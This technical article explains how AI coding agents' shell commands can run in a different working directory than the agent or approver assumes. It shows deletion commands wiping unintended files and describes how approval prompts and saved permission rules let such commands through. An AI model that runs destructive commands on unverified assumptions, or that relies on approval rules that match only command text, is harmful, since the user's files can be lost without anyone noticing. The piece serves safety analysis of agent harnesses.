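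In the July case, the main folder was on a branch called `dev`, and a second worktree was on `feature`. The agent requested that `git reset --hard origin/feature` and then a merge run in the second worktree, but both ran in the main folder and rewrote `dev`. The remote copy was unharmed only because the server rejected the push that followed. Read-only commands, such as one that prints the repository's top folder, had often run in the correct worktree. An agent could therefore confirm that it was in the correct worktree and still have its next command run somewhere else.

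The user of version 3.17.8 tested the fault with four calls:

```
pwd     (requested: project_beta)     prints project_alpha
pwd     (requested: project_gamma)    prints project_alpha
cd ~/work/project_beta && pwd         prints project_beta
pwd     (no directory requested)      prints project_alpha
```

For the first two calls, the tool's output showed the requested folder as the current directory. It also included the statement that the shell's directory persists between calls, which the fourth call disproved. In the user's actual work, a search for a file's Git history in `project_beta` ran in the wrong repository and returned nothing. An agent would naturally conclude that the file had no history.

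Users disagree about when the fault occurs. The July user saw it with commands that needed approval. Another user in the same thread saw it when a command lacked full permissions, which fits the later report about sandboxed commands. There may be more than one bug. Either way, the approver sees the correct folder in the request and cannot tell from it that the command will run in another.

### Why the model does not notice

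The model has to reconstruct the directory from its history, which gets harder as the history grows. *RefactorBench* (2025) includes a small test in which language models had to track a growing series of updates to a user's preferences. Over 125 runs, failures rose roughly in proportion to the number of updates. The models were older, but the task resembles following a directory through a long series of `cd` commands, except that an old `cd` may also have been lost when the history was summarized.

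A summary or an earlier remark can also be out of date. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agents moved log files in a simulated file system and had to leave locked files alone. Occasionally a background job switched a file's lock and reported which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the earlier state. `cd ..`, `cd -` and `popd` pose the same problem, since their destination depends on where the shell was before.

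In one experiment, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the job then announced that it had locked the file. When the models acted without reasoning again, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17, although the announcement was the most recent text in their context. Qwen3-8B still moved it in 21 cases when it reasoned first. In a rerun, numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event cut Qwen3-8B's errors from 26 to 13. Larger models probably do better, and the experiment did not involve directories, but it suggests that a line such as "working in `/home/ana/shop`", written before a later `cd`, could mislead a model even when the `cd` is still in its context.

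Ordinary commands often don't reveal that the agent is in the wrong directory. `git status` works from any directory in a repository. `npm test` looks in parent directories if the current one has no `package.json`, the file that describes a project. Absolute paths work from anywhere. An agent could run ten such commands from `installer`, see plausible results, and have no reason to doubt that it was in the project root.

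Other kinds of error also take time to surface. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive mistake came at a median of step 7, while the first visible sign came at around step 16. Before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

### How often it happens

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a rate for commands run in the wrong directory, though several have counted something close to it.

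Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs from the public issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. None of their categories is specifically about the working directory, but three could include cases of it:

| Root cause | Bugs | Share | What it might include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path and directory problems | 132 | 3.4% | a session that starts in the wrong folder |
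| State reset or corruption | 72 | 1.9% | a restart that moves the shell |
| Context compaction errors | 38 | 1.0% | a summary that omits a `cd` |

The three categories add up to 6.3% of the bugs. The share caused by a wrong working directory could be higher, because some of those bugs could be in other categories, such as incorrect model output. It could also be lower, because most bugs in these three categories may have nothing to do with the working directory. The percentages are shares of closed bug reports, not of commands or sessions. Users may not notice that a command ran in the wrong folder, in which case they won't report it, or they may blame the model.

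Zhao and colleagues studied agents' actions rather than users' reports. Of the 1,184 failed runs they annotated, 30.7% went wrong because the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. This category would include mistaken beliefs about the directory, but the study doesn't separate them from other mistakes, such as taking a missing `sudo` program to mean a lack of permission. Its agents also ran in containers and used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

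Yang and colleagues had the most suitable raw material, 47,828 shell calls from real work sessions on Windows. They measured how often a command's text changed on its way to the program, for example by losing quotation marks, but not whether the command ran in the intended folder. One of their results is still relevant to counting directory errors from transcripts. When they gave a language model the transcripts of 102 failures, it attributed 97 to the agent's model, while human review and execution evidence showed that 56 came from changes to the command text along the way. A reviewer who read only the transcripts of the Cursor sessions could make the same mistake, since the output named the requested directory as the current one.

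Standard benchmarks don't measure how often agents run commands in the wrong directory. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list tracking the environment's state among seven skills such agents need, but find that evaluations mostly score the final result. An agent that runs three commands in the wrong directory, notices and recovers can still get full marks. To count such errors, researchers would need to have the operating system record the actual directory of every command, then judge which directory the model had assumed.

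## What deletion commands do from the wrong directory

The damage a deletion command does in the wrong directory depends on the command. Some commands delete anything there with a matching name, some delete everything there, and others find nothing to delete and report success.

The example in this section, including its file counts, is invented. Ben keeps three projects in `/home/ben/projects` and is working on `shop` with an agent. The file counts exclude Git's `.git` folder.

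```
/home/ben
  build/             310 files   plans for a boat
  template/           12 files   starter files for experiments
  projects/        3,000 files
    blog/            420 files
    thesis/        1,150 files   140 of them .csv measurements
    shop/          1,430 files
      .env             1 file    passwords
      src/           249 files   source code
      build/         180 files   compiled code
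      tmp/         1,000 files
        cache/       900 files
        logs/         60 files
        work/         40 files
```

Git tracks `src` and ignores the rest of `shop`. The agent has been working in `projects/shop/tmp/work` and proposes `rm -rf ../*` to empty `tmp`. Ben approves, but a reset has already returned the shell to `projects/shop`, so the command would delete the contents of `projects`, including `shop`.

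### The same path from two directories

The resolved target depends on two things, the actual directory $d_{\text{actual}}$ and the written path $p$. Ben works out his own answer in the same way, but starts from the assumed directory:

$$\text{resolved target} = R(d_{\text{actual}},\, p) \qquad \text{assumed target} = R(d_{\text{assumed}},\, p)$$

Here $R$ is the path lookup that the Linux man-pages describe. In Ben's case:

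```
projects/shop/tmp/work  +  ../*   =   projects/shop/tmp/*
projects/shop           +  ../*   =   projects/*
```

The reset moved the shell up two levels, so the deletion target moved up with it. Ben read the command correctly but still approved the deletion of all his projects.

Drift causes a wrong deletion only if the path resolves to a different target than intended and something exists there. An absolute path resolves to the same target from any directory, so drift doesn't affect it. A relative path with an ordinary name is less likely to cause damage than `../*`, since `rm -rf build` only deletes something in a directory that contains something called `build`. The pattern `../*` nearly always matches something because the parent directory contains at least the current one.

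From `/home/ben/projects`, `../*` covers Ben's home directory. From `/tmp` or `/`, it covers the top level of the whole file system, including `/home`. File permissions would protect most of the system from an ordinary user's `rm`, but they wouldn't protect Ben's own files. They hardly limit an agent that runs as root, as many do in containers.

The path in a deletion command can also come from an earlier command's output. CLI Agent Spec's *Working Directory Sensitivity*, a page of design advice for command-line tools, describes an agent that stores relative paths from a file listing and later uses them from another directory. `git diff --name-only`, for example, normally prints paths relative to the top of the repository, even when the agent runs it from `src`. If the agent then passes one of those paths to `rm` while still in `src`, the command will either find no file or delete the wrong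 one, even though the agent copied the path correctly.

### rm with names and wildcards

`rm` never receives the `*`. The shell replaces it with a list of matching names before it starts the program, and rsync's manual points out that this is true of all POSIX-style programs. Ben has the first of these commands in mind, but the shell runs the second:

```
rm -rf ../cache ../logs ../work
rm -rf ../blog ../shop ../thesis
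```

From then on, `rm` treats the three projects as if someone had typed their names. POSIX (The Open Group, 2024) requires it to delete everything inside each folder and then the folder itself. `rm` deletes symbolic links without following them, so deleting a link to a photo archive would leave the photos in place.

By default, Bash's `*` skips names that start with a dot, so a hidden file directly inside `projects` would survive. But `shop/.env` and `shop/.git` are still deleted, because `rm -r` deletes everything inside the folders it is given, including hidden files. Ben loses 3,000 files instead of 1,000, plus the local Git history that he might have used to restore them.

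Even the command Ben meant to approve would have deleted the folder the shell was in, because `../*` matches `../work`. After the reset, `../*` matches `../shop`, so the command deletes the project root while the shell is still in it.

The `-f` option turns off prompts, but `rm` would not have prompted Ben without it either. Under POSIX, `rm` without `-f` or `-i` prompts only for write-protected files, and only when its input comes from a terminal, which many harnesses don't connect.

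The `-i` option makes `rm` prompt before deleting each file, even without a terminal, and GNU `rm` adds `-I`, which prompts once before a recursive deletion. With either option, `rm` reads the reply from standard input, which in Anthropic's API sample is the pipe that carries commands to Bash. `rm` would probably read the harness's next line, the `echo` that prints the marker, and treat it as a no. The files would survive, but the session would hang until the deadline.

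### When the folder is missing

Suppose Ben wants to delete the compiled code. The agent proposes `rm -rf build`, and Ben assumes it will run in `projects/shop`, but an earlier `cd` with an empty variable has left the shell in `/home/ben`. That directory also has a `build` folder, which holds the boat plans, so `rm` deletes them and prints nothing.

If the shell had been in `shop/src` instead, the command would have found no `build` folder. It would still have printed nothing and exited with status 0. POSIX specifies that with `-f`, a missing file produces no message and does not change the exit status. The three outcomes therefore look the same to the agent:

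| Actual directory | What `rm -rf build` deletes | Output | Exit status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/home/ben/projects/shop` | 180 compiled files | none | 0 |
| `/home/ben` | 310 files of boat plans | none | 0 |
| `/home/ben/projects/shop/src` | nothing | none | 0 |

Without `-f`, the last of these commands would have printed "No such file or directory" and returned a nonzero exit status, giving the model a reason to run `pwd`. With `-f`, the command reports no error, and the next command runs in the same wrong directory. If that command rebuilds the project, the compiler may write new files among the old ones, and an outdated file could end up in a release.

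In Claude Code, the `-f` flag can preserve the drift. If `src` has no `build` folder, `cd src && rm -rf build` deletes nothing but still succeeds, so the session stays in `src`. With `rm -r`, the command would fail and leave the session in its original directory.

A wildcard deletion can also delete nothing without giving an error. When nothing matches `*.log`, Bash by default passes the pattern to `rm` unchanged. `rm -f` then looks for a file literally named `*.log`, finds none and exits with a success status.

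POSIX requires `rm -f` to report an error when it can't delete a file that exists. Running `rm -rf ../*` from `/tmp` would therefore print many permission errors for system files, while deleting whatever Ben's account could delete.

### find and its starting point

`find` searches a directory and everything below it, and its `-delete` action deletes each match. If the command doesn't name a directory, GNU `find` searches the current one, so `find -delete` and `find . -delete` both delete everything below whichever directory the shell is in.

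A search covers every level below its starting point, so what it reaches depends on which way the shell has drifted. If the shell is higher in the directory tree than the approver thinks, the search covers the intended area and more. If the shell is further down, the search covers only part of that area, and its output doesn't show what was missed.

Suppose the agent wants to delete 25 exported `.csv` files, the only ones in `tmp`, and proposes:

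```
find .. -name '*.csv' -delete
```

The command searches `tmp` when run from `tmp/work`. When run from `shop`, it searches all of `projects` and also deletes the 140 measurements in `thesis`. The file pattern limits the damage, but it doesn't keep the search inside the right project.

According to GNU's manual, the order of the terms matters too. `find` evaluates them from left to right, so `find . -delete -name '*.csv'` deletes each file before checking its name. `-delete` also fails on a folder that isn't empty. Unlike `rm -rf build`, `find . -name build -delete` would therefore print an error and leave a non-empty `build` folder in place.

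People made both mistakes before agents existed. In *Unexpected deletions*, a bug report to the developers of GNU find, a user called mee (2023) describes putting `-delete` before the file pattern and losing a whole tree of recovered files. The files survived in a synchronized copy on another machine. To investigate, mee created a folder called `~/test`, but forgot to run `cd test` before trying out `find -delete`. The command ran in the home directory and, in mee's words, "broke my whole profile with no warning". As in Ben's case, the shell was not in the assumed directory, but here the reason was a `cd` that mee had never run.

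### git clean

`git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track, starting from the current directory. Git's manual explains the letters in `git clean -fdx`:

- `-f` is necessary because, by default, Git refuses to delete anything without it.
- `-d` includes untracked folders.
- `-x` includes files that Git would normally ignore, such as compiled code.

The command contains no path, so an approver has nothing to check against the folder tree. It would delete 40 scratch files if run from `tmp/work`, but from `projects/shop` it deletes `.env`, `build` and `tmp`, a total of 1,181 files. Ben can regenerate most of them, but not the passwords in `.env`. The command would also delete any new source file that he hadn't yet added to Git.

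`git clean` deletes untracked files, which Git normally has no copy of. It leaves tracked files alone, including any uncommitted edits in them. It also works only inside a repository, so if the shell had drifted up to `/home/ben/projects`, which isn't in one, Git would have stopped with an error.

Some people keep their whole home directory in Git to track configuration files. If Ben did this, running `git clean -fdx` from `/home/ben` could delete the boat plans. It would not delete `shop`, because `git clean` skips untracked repositories inside another repository unless the command includes a second `-f`.

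Unlike `rm`, `git clean` lists what it removes unless the command includes `-q`. A line such as `Removing .env` could let the model notice the mistake, but only after the file was deleted.

### mv and rsync

`mv` destroys a file when it puts another one in its place. Suppose the agent wants to try some sample settings in the scratch folder:

```
mv /tmp/sample/.env .
```

The source is an absolute path, so `mv` finds it from any directory, but the destination, `.`, is whichever directory the shell is actually in. The sample would have been the only `.env` in `tmp/work`. In `projects/shop`, it replaces Ben's real one, and `mv` normally doesn't prompt before overwriting a file that Ben can write to.

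A relative source path is safer because `mv`, even with `-f`, prints an error if it can't find the file. This exposes some drift that `rm -f` would hide.

A missing destination folder can be worse. Suppose the agent has created a folder called `archive` in `tmp/work` and now moves the thesis measurements into it one by one:

```
mv /home/ben/projects/thesis/jan.csv archive
mv /home/ben/projects/thesis/feb.csv archive
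```

After the reset, the actual directory has no `archive` folder. The first command therefore renames `jan.csv` to `archive`, and the second overwrites that file with `feb.csv`. If the agent moves all 140 files this way, every command succeeds and only the last file remains.

`rsync` copies one folder to another. With `--delete`, it also removes anything in the destination that the source doesn't contain. Its manual warns that this option "can be dangerous if used incorrectly". If the agent wants to reset the scratch folder to the 12 template files, it might propose:

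```
rsync -a --delete /home/ben/template/ .
```

Running this command from `projects/shop` makes the project match the template. It deletes the source code, the passwords and the `.git` folder, and leaves 12 files.

`rsync --delete` can delete the wrong files even when the destination is an absolute path, because it removes destination files that are missing from the source. If the shell is in an empty folder, `rsync -a --delete ./ /home/ben/backup/` empties the backup.

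`rsync` turns off deletion when it hits a read error on the source side, so if the source folder doesn't exist, it should report an error and delete nothing. Ending the source path in `/*` also prevents deletion at the top level of the destination, because the shell then gives `rsync` a list of individual items instead of a folder to match.

### What rm's protections stop

GNU `rm` refuses to delete the root of the file system or any path whose last part is `.` or `..`, which covers the working directory, its parent and paths such as `build/..`. Neither check stops the `rm -rf ../*` that Ben approved, because the shell expands the wildcard first and each resulting path ends in an ordinary name.

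David MacKenzie added the dot rule for paths such as `path/..` in April 1991, according to a change log entry that a user quoted on the GNU coreutils mailing list in 2023. POSIX requires the rule, and The Open Group explains that it guards against commands like `rm -r .*`. In many shells, `.*` matches `..` as well as hidden files, so without the rule, a command meant to delete hidden files would also delete the parent folder.

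The rule depends on how the command names the directory. In `projects/shop`, GNU `rm` rejects `rm -rf .`, but each of these commands gets through:

- `rm -rf *` deletes everything except hidden files.
- `rm -rf "$PWD"` deletes the whole folder.
- `find . -delete` empties the folder, including hidden files.

`rm` refuses to delete `..`, but it checks each path separately, so `rm -rf .. *` prints an error about `..` and then deletes everything that `*` matched.

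One user complained in a bug report to GNU that `rm` refuses to delete the current directory. The user would `cd` into a folder and run `rm -fr .`, which felt safer than naming the folder from outside. This is safe only if the `cd` worked and the shell is still in that folder, and drift means it may not be. But the refusal may encourage people to type `*` instead, which has no such protection.

The root check serves a different purpose, catching mistakes like `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, where a stray space turns one path into two (GNU, *Treating / specially*). A September 2006 change (Eggert, 2006) made the check the default and extended the dot rule to `./` and `../`, which `rm` had previously tried to delete.

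The root check adds very little protection against drift. Leaving aside symbolic links and unusual mounts, a relative path can reach the root only if it ends in `.` or `..`, and the dot rule already rejects those. The check also doesn't protect the root's contents. A 2019 message on a CentOS mailing list reports that `rm -rf /*` on FreeBSD removes everything except files marked as immutable, even though `rm` refuses to remove `/` itself. With `/*`, GNU `rm` likewise receives only the names inside the root, and `../*` expands to the same folders when the shell is in `/tmp`.

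GNU `rm` also has two optional protections based on file systems. If `/home` is on its own disk partition, `--preserve-root=all` would stop `rm` from deleting `../home` when run from `/tmp`, because it rejects any path on a different file system from its parent folder. `--one-file-system` wouldn't, because it only skips folders on a different file system from the path in the command, which here is `../home` itself. Neither option would have saved Ben's projects, which share a file system with their parent folder.

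These details depend on which `rm` is installed. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* that Ubuntu 26.10 replaces the GNU versions of `rm`, `cp` and `mv` with a Rust reimplementation called uutils. Earlier versions of the Rust `rm` refused to delete `.` but not `./`, because the check overlooked paths with a trailing slash, according to OSV's vulnerability entry *GHSA-89p7-7cq3-hhr2* (2026). `rm -rf ./` therefore deleted everything in the current directory and then printed `cannot remove './': Invalid input`.

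That message is worse than no message, because a model or a person would naturally conclude that `rm` had deleted nothing. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35363* (2026) warns that users may miss their chance to recover the files. The security firm Zellic found the flaw during an audit for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. Version 0.6.0 fixes it. The release before Ubuntu 26.10 kept GNU's `rm` as the default, but its Rust package was already at version 0.8.0, according to a reply to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, so 26.10 should include the fix.

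### The commands side by side

In the two `build` rows, Ben assumes the shell is in `projects/shop`, and the actual directory is in parentheses. In the other rows, he assumes the shell is in `projects/shop/tmp/work`, but it is in `projects/shop`.

| Command | Assumed target | Resolved target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `rm -rf ../*` | contents of `shop/tmp` | contents of `projects` | deletes all three projects, 3,000 files |
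| `rm -rf build` (`/home/ben`) | `shop/build` | `/home/ben/build` | deletes the boat plans |
| `rm -rf build` (`shop/src`) | `shop/build` | `shop/src/build`, which does not exist | deletes nothing and reports success |
| `rm -rf *` | contents of `tmp/work` | contents of `shop`, except hidden files | deletes 1,429 files; `.env` and `.git` survive |
| `rm -rf ..` | `shop/tmp` | `projects` | `rm` refuses |
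| `rm -rf ./` | `tmp/work` | `shop` | GNU `rm` refuses; Rust `rm` before 0.6.0 empties the project |
| `find .. -name '*.csv' -delete` | 25 exports in `shop/tmp` | 165 files across `projects` | also deletes the 140 measurements |
| `find -delete` | contents of `tmp/work` | contents of `shop` | empties the project, including `.git` |
| `git clean -fdx` | 40 scratch files | 1,181 files that Git doesn't track | deletes the passwords, `build` and `tmp` |
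| `mv /tmp/sample/.env .` | a new `tmp/work/.env` | the existing `shop/.env` | overwrites the passwords |
| `rsync -a --delete /home/ben/template/ .` | `tmp/work` | `shop` | leaves only the 12 template files |

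## What approval prompts and permission checks know about the directory

An approver can catch a deletion in the wrong directory only if the prompt gives the location or if they have kept track of it themselves. For Ana's command, a prompt could contain any of these lines:

```
rm -rf build
rm -rf build      in /home/ana/shop/installer
rm -rf build      deletes /home/ana/shop/installer/build
```

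The command alone could apply to either of her `build` folders. If she also sees the actual directory, she can work out which one is the target. The last line shows her the resolved target directly.

### What the prompt shows

The documentation for Seqera AI, a command-line assistant, includes nearly the same command. The example prompt in Seqera's *Command approval* shows `rm -rf ./build/` and lets the user approve, reject or edit it. Seqera AI asks before every `rm` in every mode, so Ana would see this prompt, but she couldn't tell from it which folder was at risk, because `./` only means the current directory.

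Anthropic's example of a Claude Code prompt contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a line stating that the command requires approval, and the possible answers, but no directory. The model writes the description, so it reflects the directory the model assumes. Ana might read "Remove compiled files" above `rm -rf build`, which would reinforce her mistake.

She wouldn't have seen a prompt for the earlier `cd installer` either, because Claude Code treats a `cd` to a directory inside the project as read-only and runs it without asking. Someone who follows a session only through its prompts sees the deletion but not the directory change before it.

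In Codex, whether the approver sees the working directory depends on the program that displays the request. OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a source-code comparison of several agents, shows that each Codex request includes the directory. The terminal interface it describes displays only the command and any reason given. But OpenAI's code for running Codex as an MCP server includes both the command and the directory in the question, which for Ana would read: "Allow Codex to run `rm -rf build` in `/home/ana/shop/installer`?"

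Some Codex prompts have not shown even the full command. In January 2026, approval boxes in the VS Code extension and the Codex app could appear empty. OpenAI's *Chore: add cmd related info to exec approval request* fixed this by adding the command and the directory to the request. On OpenAI's forum, *Approval only showing start of command* describes a prompt on macOS that left out everything after `&&`. Such a prompt would shorten `cd installer && rm -rf build` to `cd installer`, hiding the deletion.

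Cursor's approval prompts used to omit the working directory. In the feature request *Cursor IDE terminal approval requests*, Jack_Williams1 wrote that approving commands felt unsafe without it. Cursor's staff replied that every shell request included the directory but the interface didn't display it. The user later closed the request because the latest version displayed the directory. Displaying it helps only if the command runs there, and Cursor's shell has not always run commands in the requested directory.

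Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in VS Code, tells users to review the tool's name and input parameters. It describes how to approve a terminal command once, for a session or permanently, but doesn't say that the approval prompt shows a directory.

A prompt can also show the wrong directory. Crush, an open-source terminal agent, keeps a persistent shell, but its permission dialog always showed the directory where that shell had started. Ana would have seen `/home/ana/shop` beside a command about to run in `installer`. That is worse than showing no directory, because it would have confirmed her mistaken assumption that the shell was still in `shop`. Becker's fix, *sec: show persistent shell path in permission dialog*, changed a few lines so that the dialog shows the shell's current directory.

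| Tool | What the prompt shows besides a shell command |
| --- | --- |
| Seqera AI | nothing about the location |
| Claude Code, documented example | a description |
| OpenCode | a description |
| Codex in the terminal, as OpenOxide describes it | sometimes a reason |
| Codex as an MCP server | the working directory |
| Crush, after the fix | the shell's current directory |
| Cursor, recent versions | the working directory |

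None of these prompts shows the resolved target of a shell command. Showing the working directory would probably have been enough for Ana, who only needed to notice the word `installer`. Ben would have seen `/home/ben/projects/shop` beside `rm -rf ../*`, but he would still have had to work out that `..` is `projects` and that the wildcard covers all three of his projects.

Prompts for file tools sometimes show a resolved target. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, when Cursor asks to read a file outside the workspace, the prompt shows the full path. In Claude Code's Auto mode, if the agent tries to edit a file that appears to be in the project but a symbolic link leads outside, the prompt shows where the write would end up. The harness can resolve a file tool's target because the tool has one path in a known field, but a shell command can contain several paths, wildcards and variables, which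 the harness would have to interpret as Bash would.

### When no prompt appears

Ana can't notice that a command is running in the wrong directory if the harness doesn't ask her to approve it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset called Auto, in which Codex runs commands in the workspace automatically and asks before it edits files outside the workspace or uses the network. Both of Ana's `build` folders are inside the workspace, so Codex could delete either one without asking. An automatic reviewer wouldn't help, because Codex sends it only the actions that would otherwise need her approval.

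Other tools have separate rules for deletion. Cursor has a protection against the agent deleting files automatically, including with `rm`, even in a mode that would otherwise run the command. Seqera AI always requires approval for `rm`, but its default mode runs `mv` without approval when the files stay in the workspace. As the `.env` example showed, `mv` can overwrite a file in the wrong directory, so a list of dangerous commands doesn't cover every way to lose a file.

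A user can also check the harness's directory before approving anything. Codex 0.149.0 added two interchangeable commands for this, `/pwd` and `/cwd`, in August 2026. Before that version, users had to find the path among the token counts and model details in the output of `/status`. According to *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026), `/pwd` prints the session's workspace root, not the shell's `$PWD`. If the agent sets `workdir` to `installer`, `/pwd` can still correctly print `/home/ana/shop`, and Ana could take that as confirmation that the deletion is safe.

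### When the directory changes after the prompt appears

An approval prompt shows the shell's working directory when the harness created the request. The command runs only after the approver answers, and the shell may have moved to another directory by then. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because a fact can change between when someone checks it and when a program relies on it.

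Suppose Ana's agent has a live shell in `/home/ana/shop`, and the model requests `cd installer` and `rm -rf build` in the same response. A harness that prepares its prompts too early could then do this:

1. It displays the deletion with `/home/ana/shop` beside it.
2. It runs `cd installer`, which needs no approval, while Ana is reading.
3. Ana sees the project root and approves.
4. The shell deletes `/home/ana/shop/installer/build`.

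The prompt was correct when it appeared, but the `cd` changed the directory before the deletion ran. Running the commands in order, as Anthropic tells developers to do, doesn't prevent this. The harness also has to wait for the `cd` to finish before it creates the prompt for the deletion, or compare the directories again just before it runs the command. The patch to Crush makes it read the shell's directory when it creates the request, but adds no later comparison.

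Codex queues further requests while the user is deciding on one. Each request has its own directory field, so a `cd` in one can't change where the next one runs. But an earlier command can still change what is in the directory. If Ana approves `mv installer/build build`, the hand-written scripts in `installer/build` end up inside `build`, the folder of compiled files. A queued `rm -rf build` then deletes both, even though it runs in the directory listed in its request.

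OpenCode's prompts have no time limit, so a command that Ana finds waiting in the morning may have been there all night. One answer can also approve several requests. When a user chooses "Allow always", OpenCode saves a rule, checks every pending request in that session against it, and runs the ones that the rule covers. For shell commands, the rule is typically a prefix such as `npm run *`, so an `npm run clean` further down the queue could run before Ana has read it.

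Claude Code lets the approver attach a note to an answer. If Ana selects Yes and adds "only the one in the project root", Claude Code runs the command before sending her note to the model. For the note to change what runs, she has to select No. The model then receives the note as the reason for the refusal and can propose a corrected command.

When one of Claude Code's file tools opens a file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved. This works because the harness opens the file itself. The harness can't do the same for `rm -rf build`, because it only passes the text to the shell.

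### Saved approvals that match text

Saved approvals make the time between check and use much longer. Ana might approve a command on Monday, and the saved rule might match it in a different directory on Friday.

In Claude Code, "Yes, and don't ask again" stores a rule in a settings file at the root of the Git repository. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, including its subdirectories and worktrees. It matches the text of the command, so if Ana has a rule for exactly `rm -rf build`, it covers whichever `build` folder is in the shell's current directory, whether that folder holds compiled files, hand-written scripts or anything else.

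Anthropic's current page limits such approvals to the repository. An older version said they last "permanently per project directory and command", which a reader could easily take to mean the working directory. Unlike Bash rules, Claude Code's rules for its file tools are tied to a location. For example, `Edit(/docs/**)` in a project's settings covers the `docs` folder at a fixed place.

Compound commands make this more serious. Claude Code splits them at operators such as `&&` and `;` and requires permission for every part. When a user permanently approves the whole command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. In Anthropic's example, approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule for `npm test`, which then applies whatever comes before the `&&`. By the same logic, approving `cd installer && rm -rf build` would save a rule for `rm -rf build` without the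 `cd` that determined which `build` directory would be deleted.

The parts can also combine in ways that nobody approved. With a rule for `rm -rf build` in place, the agent might propose this:

```
cd docs && rm -rf build
```

The `cd` counts as read-only because `docs` is in the project, and the deletion matches the rule. Under Claude Code's general rule for compound commands, the whole command would run without a prompt, even though Ana never agreed to delete anything in `docs`.

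Claude Code limits this somewhat. A general rule for `find` can't approve a command with `-delete`. The user has to write a rule for the exact command, such as `find build -type f -delete`, which isn't possible if the command contains a `*`. But `build` is a relative path, so the exact rule has the same weakness as Ana's. Users can also write rules that always require a prompt. For example, a rule for `git clean *` causes a prompt when the agent runs `cd /tmp && git clean -f`, even in Auto mode.

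Rules named `Cd` control only `/cd`, the command a user runs to move the whole session. They don't apply to a `cd` in Bash, and the model can't use `/cd`.

VS Code's saved approvals cover either the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`. Its built-in rules require approval for `rm`, and such rules override session approvals. If these rules apply, Ana should see another prompt in `installer`. But Microsoft notes that the Copilot harness can approve commands in a sandbox before it evaluates the rules.

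### Codex's directory-specific approvals

Codex's session approvals reportedly depend on the directory. According to Mercer's *Codex Keeps Asking for Approval*, a user filed issue 37603 in Codex's public tracker on August 8, 2026. The user ran a command and chose "Allow for this session". When the user moved to another directory and ran the same command, Codex asked for approval again.

Mercer is a pen name for a team at Aident, a company that sells tools for agents, and is reporting someone else's reading of the code. In that reading, Codex stores each session approval under a key with five parts:

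$$k = (\text{environment},\ \text{command},\ \text{directory},\ \text{terminal mode},\ \text{permission profile})$$

A later request avoids the prompt only if all five parts match. If Ana approves `rm -rf build` in `/home/ana/shop`, the same text in `/home/ana/shop/installer` has a different key and needs a new approval.

Codex's code supports part of this account. Before *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests*, a session approval was described as covering future requests whose "`command` and `cwd` match exactly". The change replaced this with a reference to "the same session-scoped approval cache", which no longer specifies the key. The older wording suggests that OpenAI included the directory on purpose, so the behavior the user reported as a bug may be an intended safeguard.

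Codex also offers to save a rule for every command that starts with a certain prefix. Mercer reports that these rules last beyond the session and ignore the directory. The table shows what would happen if Ana had saved an approval while the shell was in the project root, assuming that Codex offered her a prefix rule for this command:

| Saved approval for `rm -rf build` | Same command in `shop` | Same command in `shop/installer` |
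| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, exact rule | runs | runs |
| Codex, session approval | runs | asks again |
| Codex, prefix rule | runs | runs |

The session approval is the safest of these for Ana because it stops the deletion when the directory differs from the one she approved. But in the terminal interface that OpenOxide describes, the new prompt shows only the command and perhaps a reason, so it would look just like the prompt she had already answered. Codex has detected the difference in directories, but the prompt doesn't show it. She would probably conclude that the saved approval had failed and approve the command again.

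In *VS Code OpenAI Codex keeps asking permission*, a user complains that "Approve This Session" has no effect and that the extension keeps asking for permission. The cause is unknown, but a session that moved between directories would produce the same symptom.

### The cost of asking again

Repeated prompts push people toward broader permissions. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post about Claude Code, describes a week of experiments with more than 80 command patterns. Prompts kept appearing for compound commands, such as one that changed to a repository's folder, fetched new commits and listed up to five of them. The experiment ended with a broad allowance replacing the individual patterns. The post notes that the prompts don't show which check caused them. A documented rule may be responsible. Under this rule, Claude Code asks for approval whenever a command combines `git` with a `cd` into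 a different directory, because `git` can run scripts stored there. This check doesn't trigger a prompt if the `cd` leads to the shell's current directory.

Cursor 1.6.45, from September 2025, had no such exception, and rahilsondhi reported a similar problem with it in *`cd` and allowlist*. The user had allowed `docker compose`, but the agent put a `cd` in front of it. Since `cd` wasn't on the allowlist, Cursor asked for approval, even though the `cd` led to the directory the user was already working in. The user didn't want to allow `cd` everywhere, fearing the damage that might follow, and Cursor's staff agreed that it shouldn't be on the allowlist.

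They were right to be cautious, because once `cd` is on such a list, every other allowed command can run in any directory the agent chooses. Keeping it off lets the user see each move, which Ana couldn't. But most moves in a coding session are harmless, and a person who has approved 50 of them is unlikely to study the next one. Claude Code's exception for a `cd` that doesn't change the directory seems a good compromise, because it removes a useless prompt without hiding a real move.

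Including the directory in a saved approval also matters more for some commands than others. Running tests in the wrong folder wastes a minute, while running `rm -rf build` there may delete work that nobody can restore. Codex's key reportedly treats both commands the same way. A user tired of approving `npm test` in each folder may choose a prefix rule, learn that it stops the prompts, and then do the same for a command that deletes files.

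### Path checks with the wrong starting point

Harnesses match commands against rules and also check whether a path is inside the area where the agent may write. This check needs the directory where the permitted area begins. For a relative path, it also needs a starting directory, as the operating system does. Four agents have had errors in this check.

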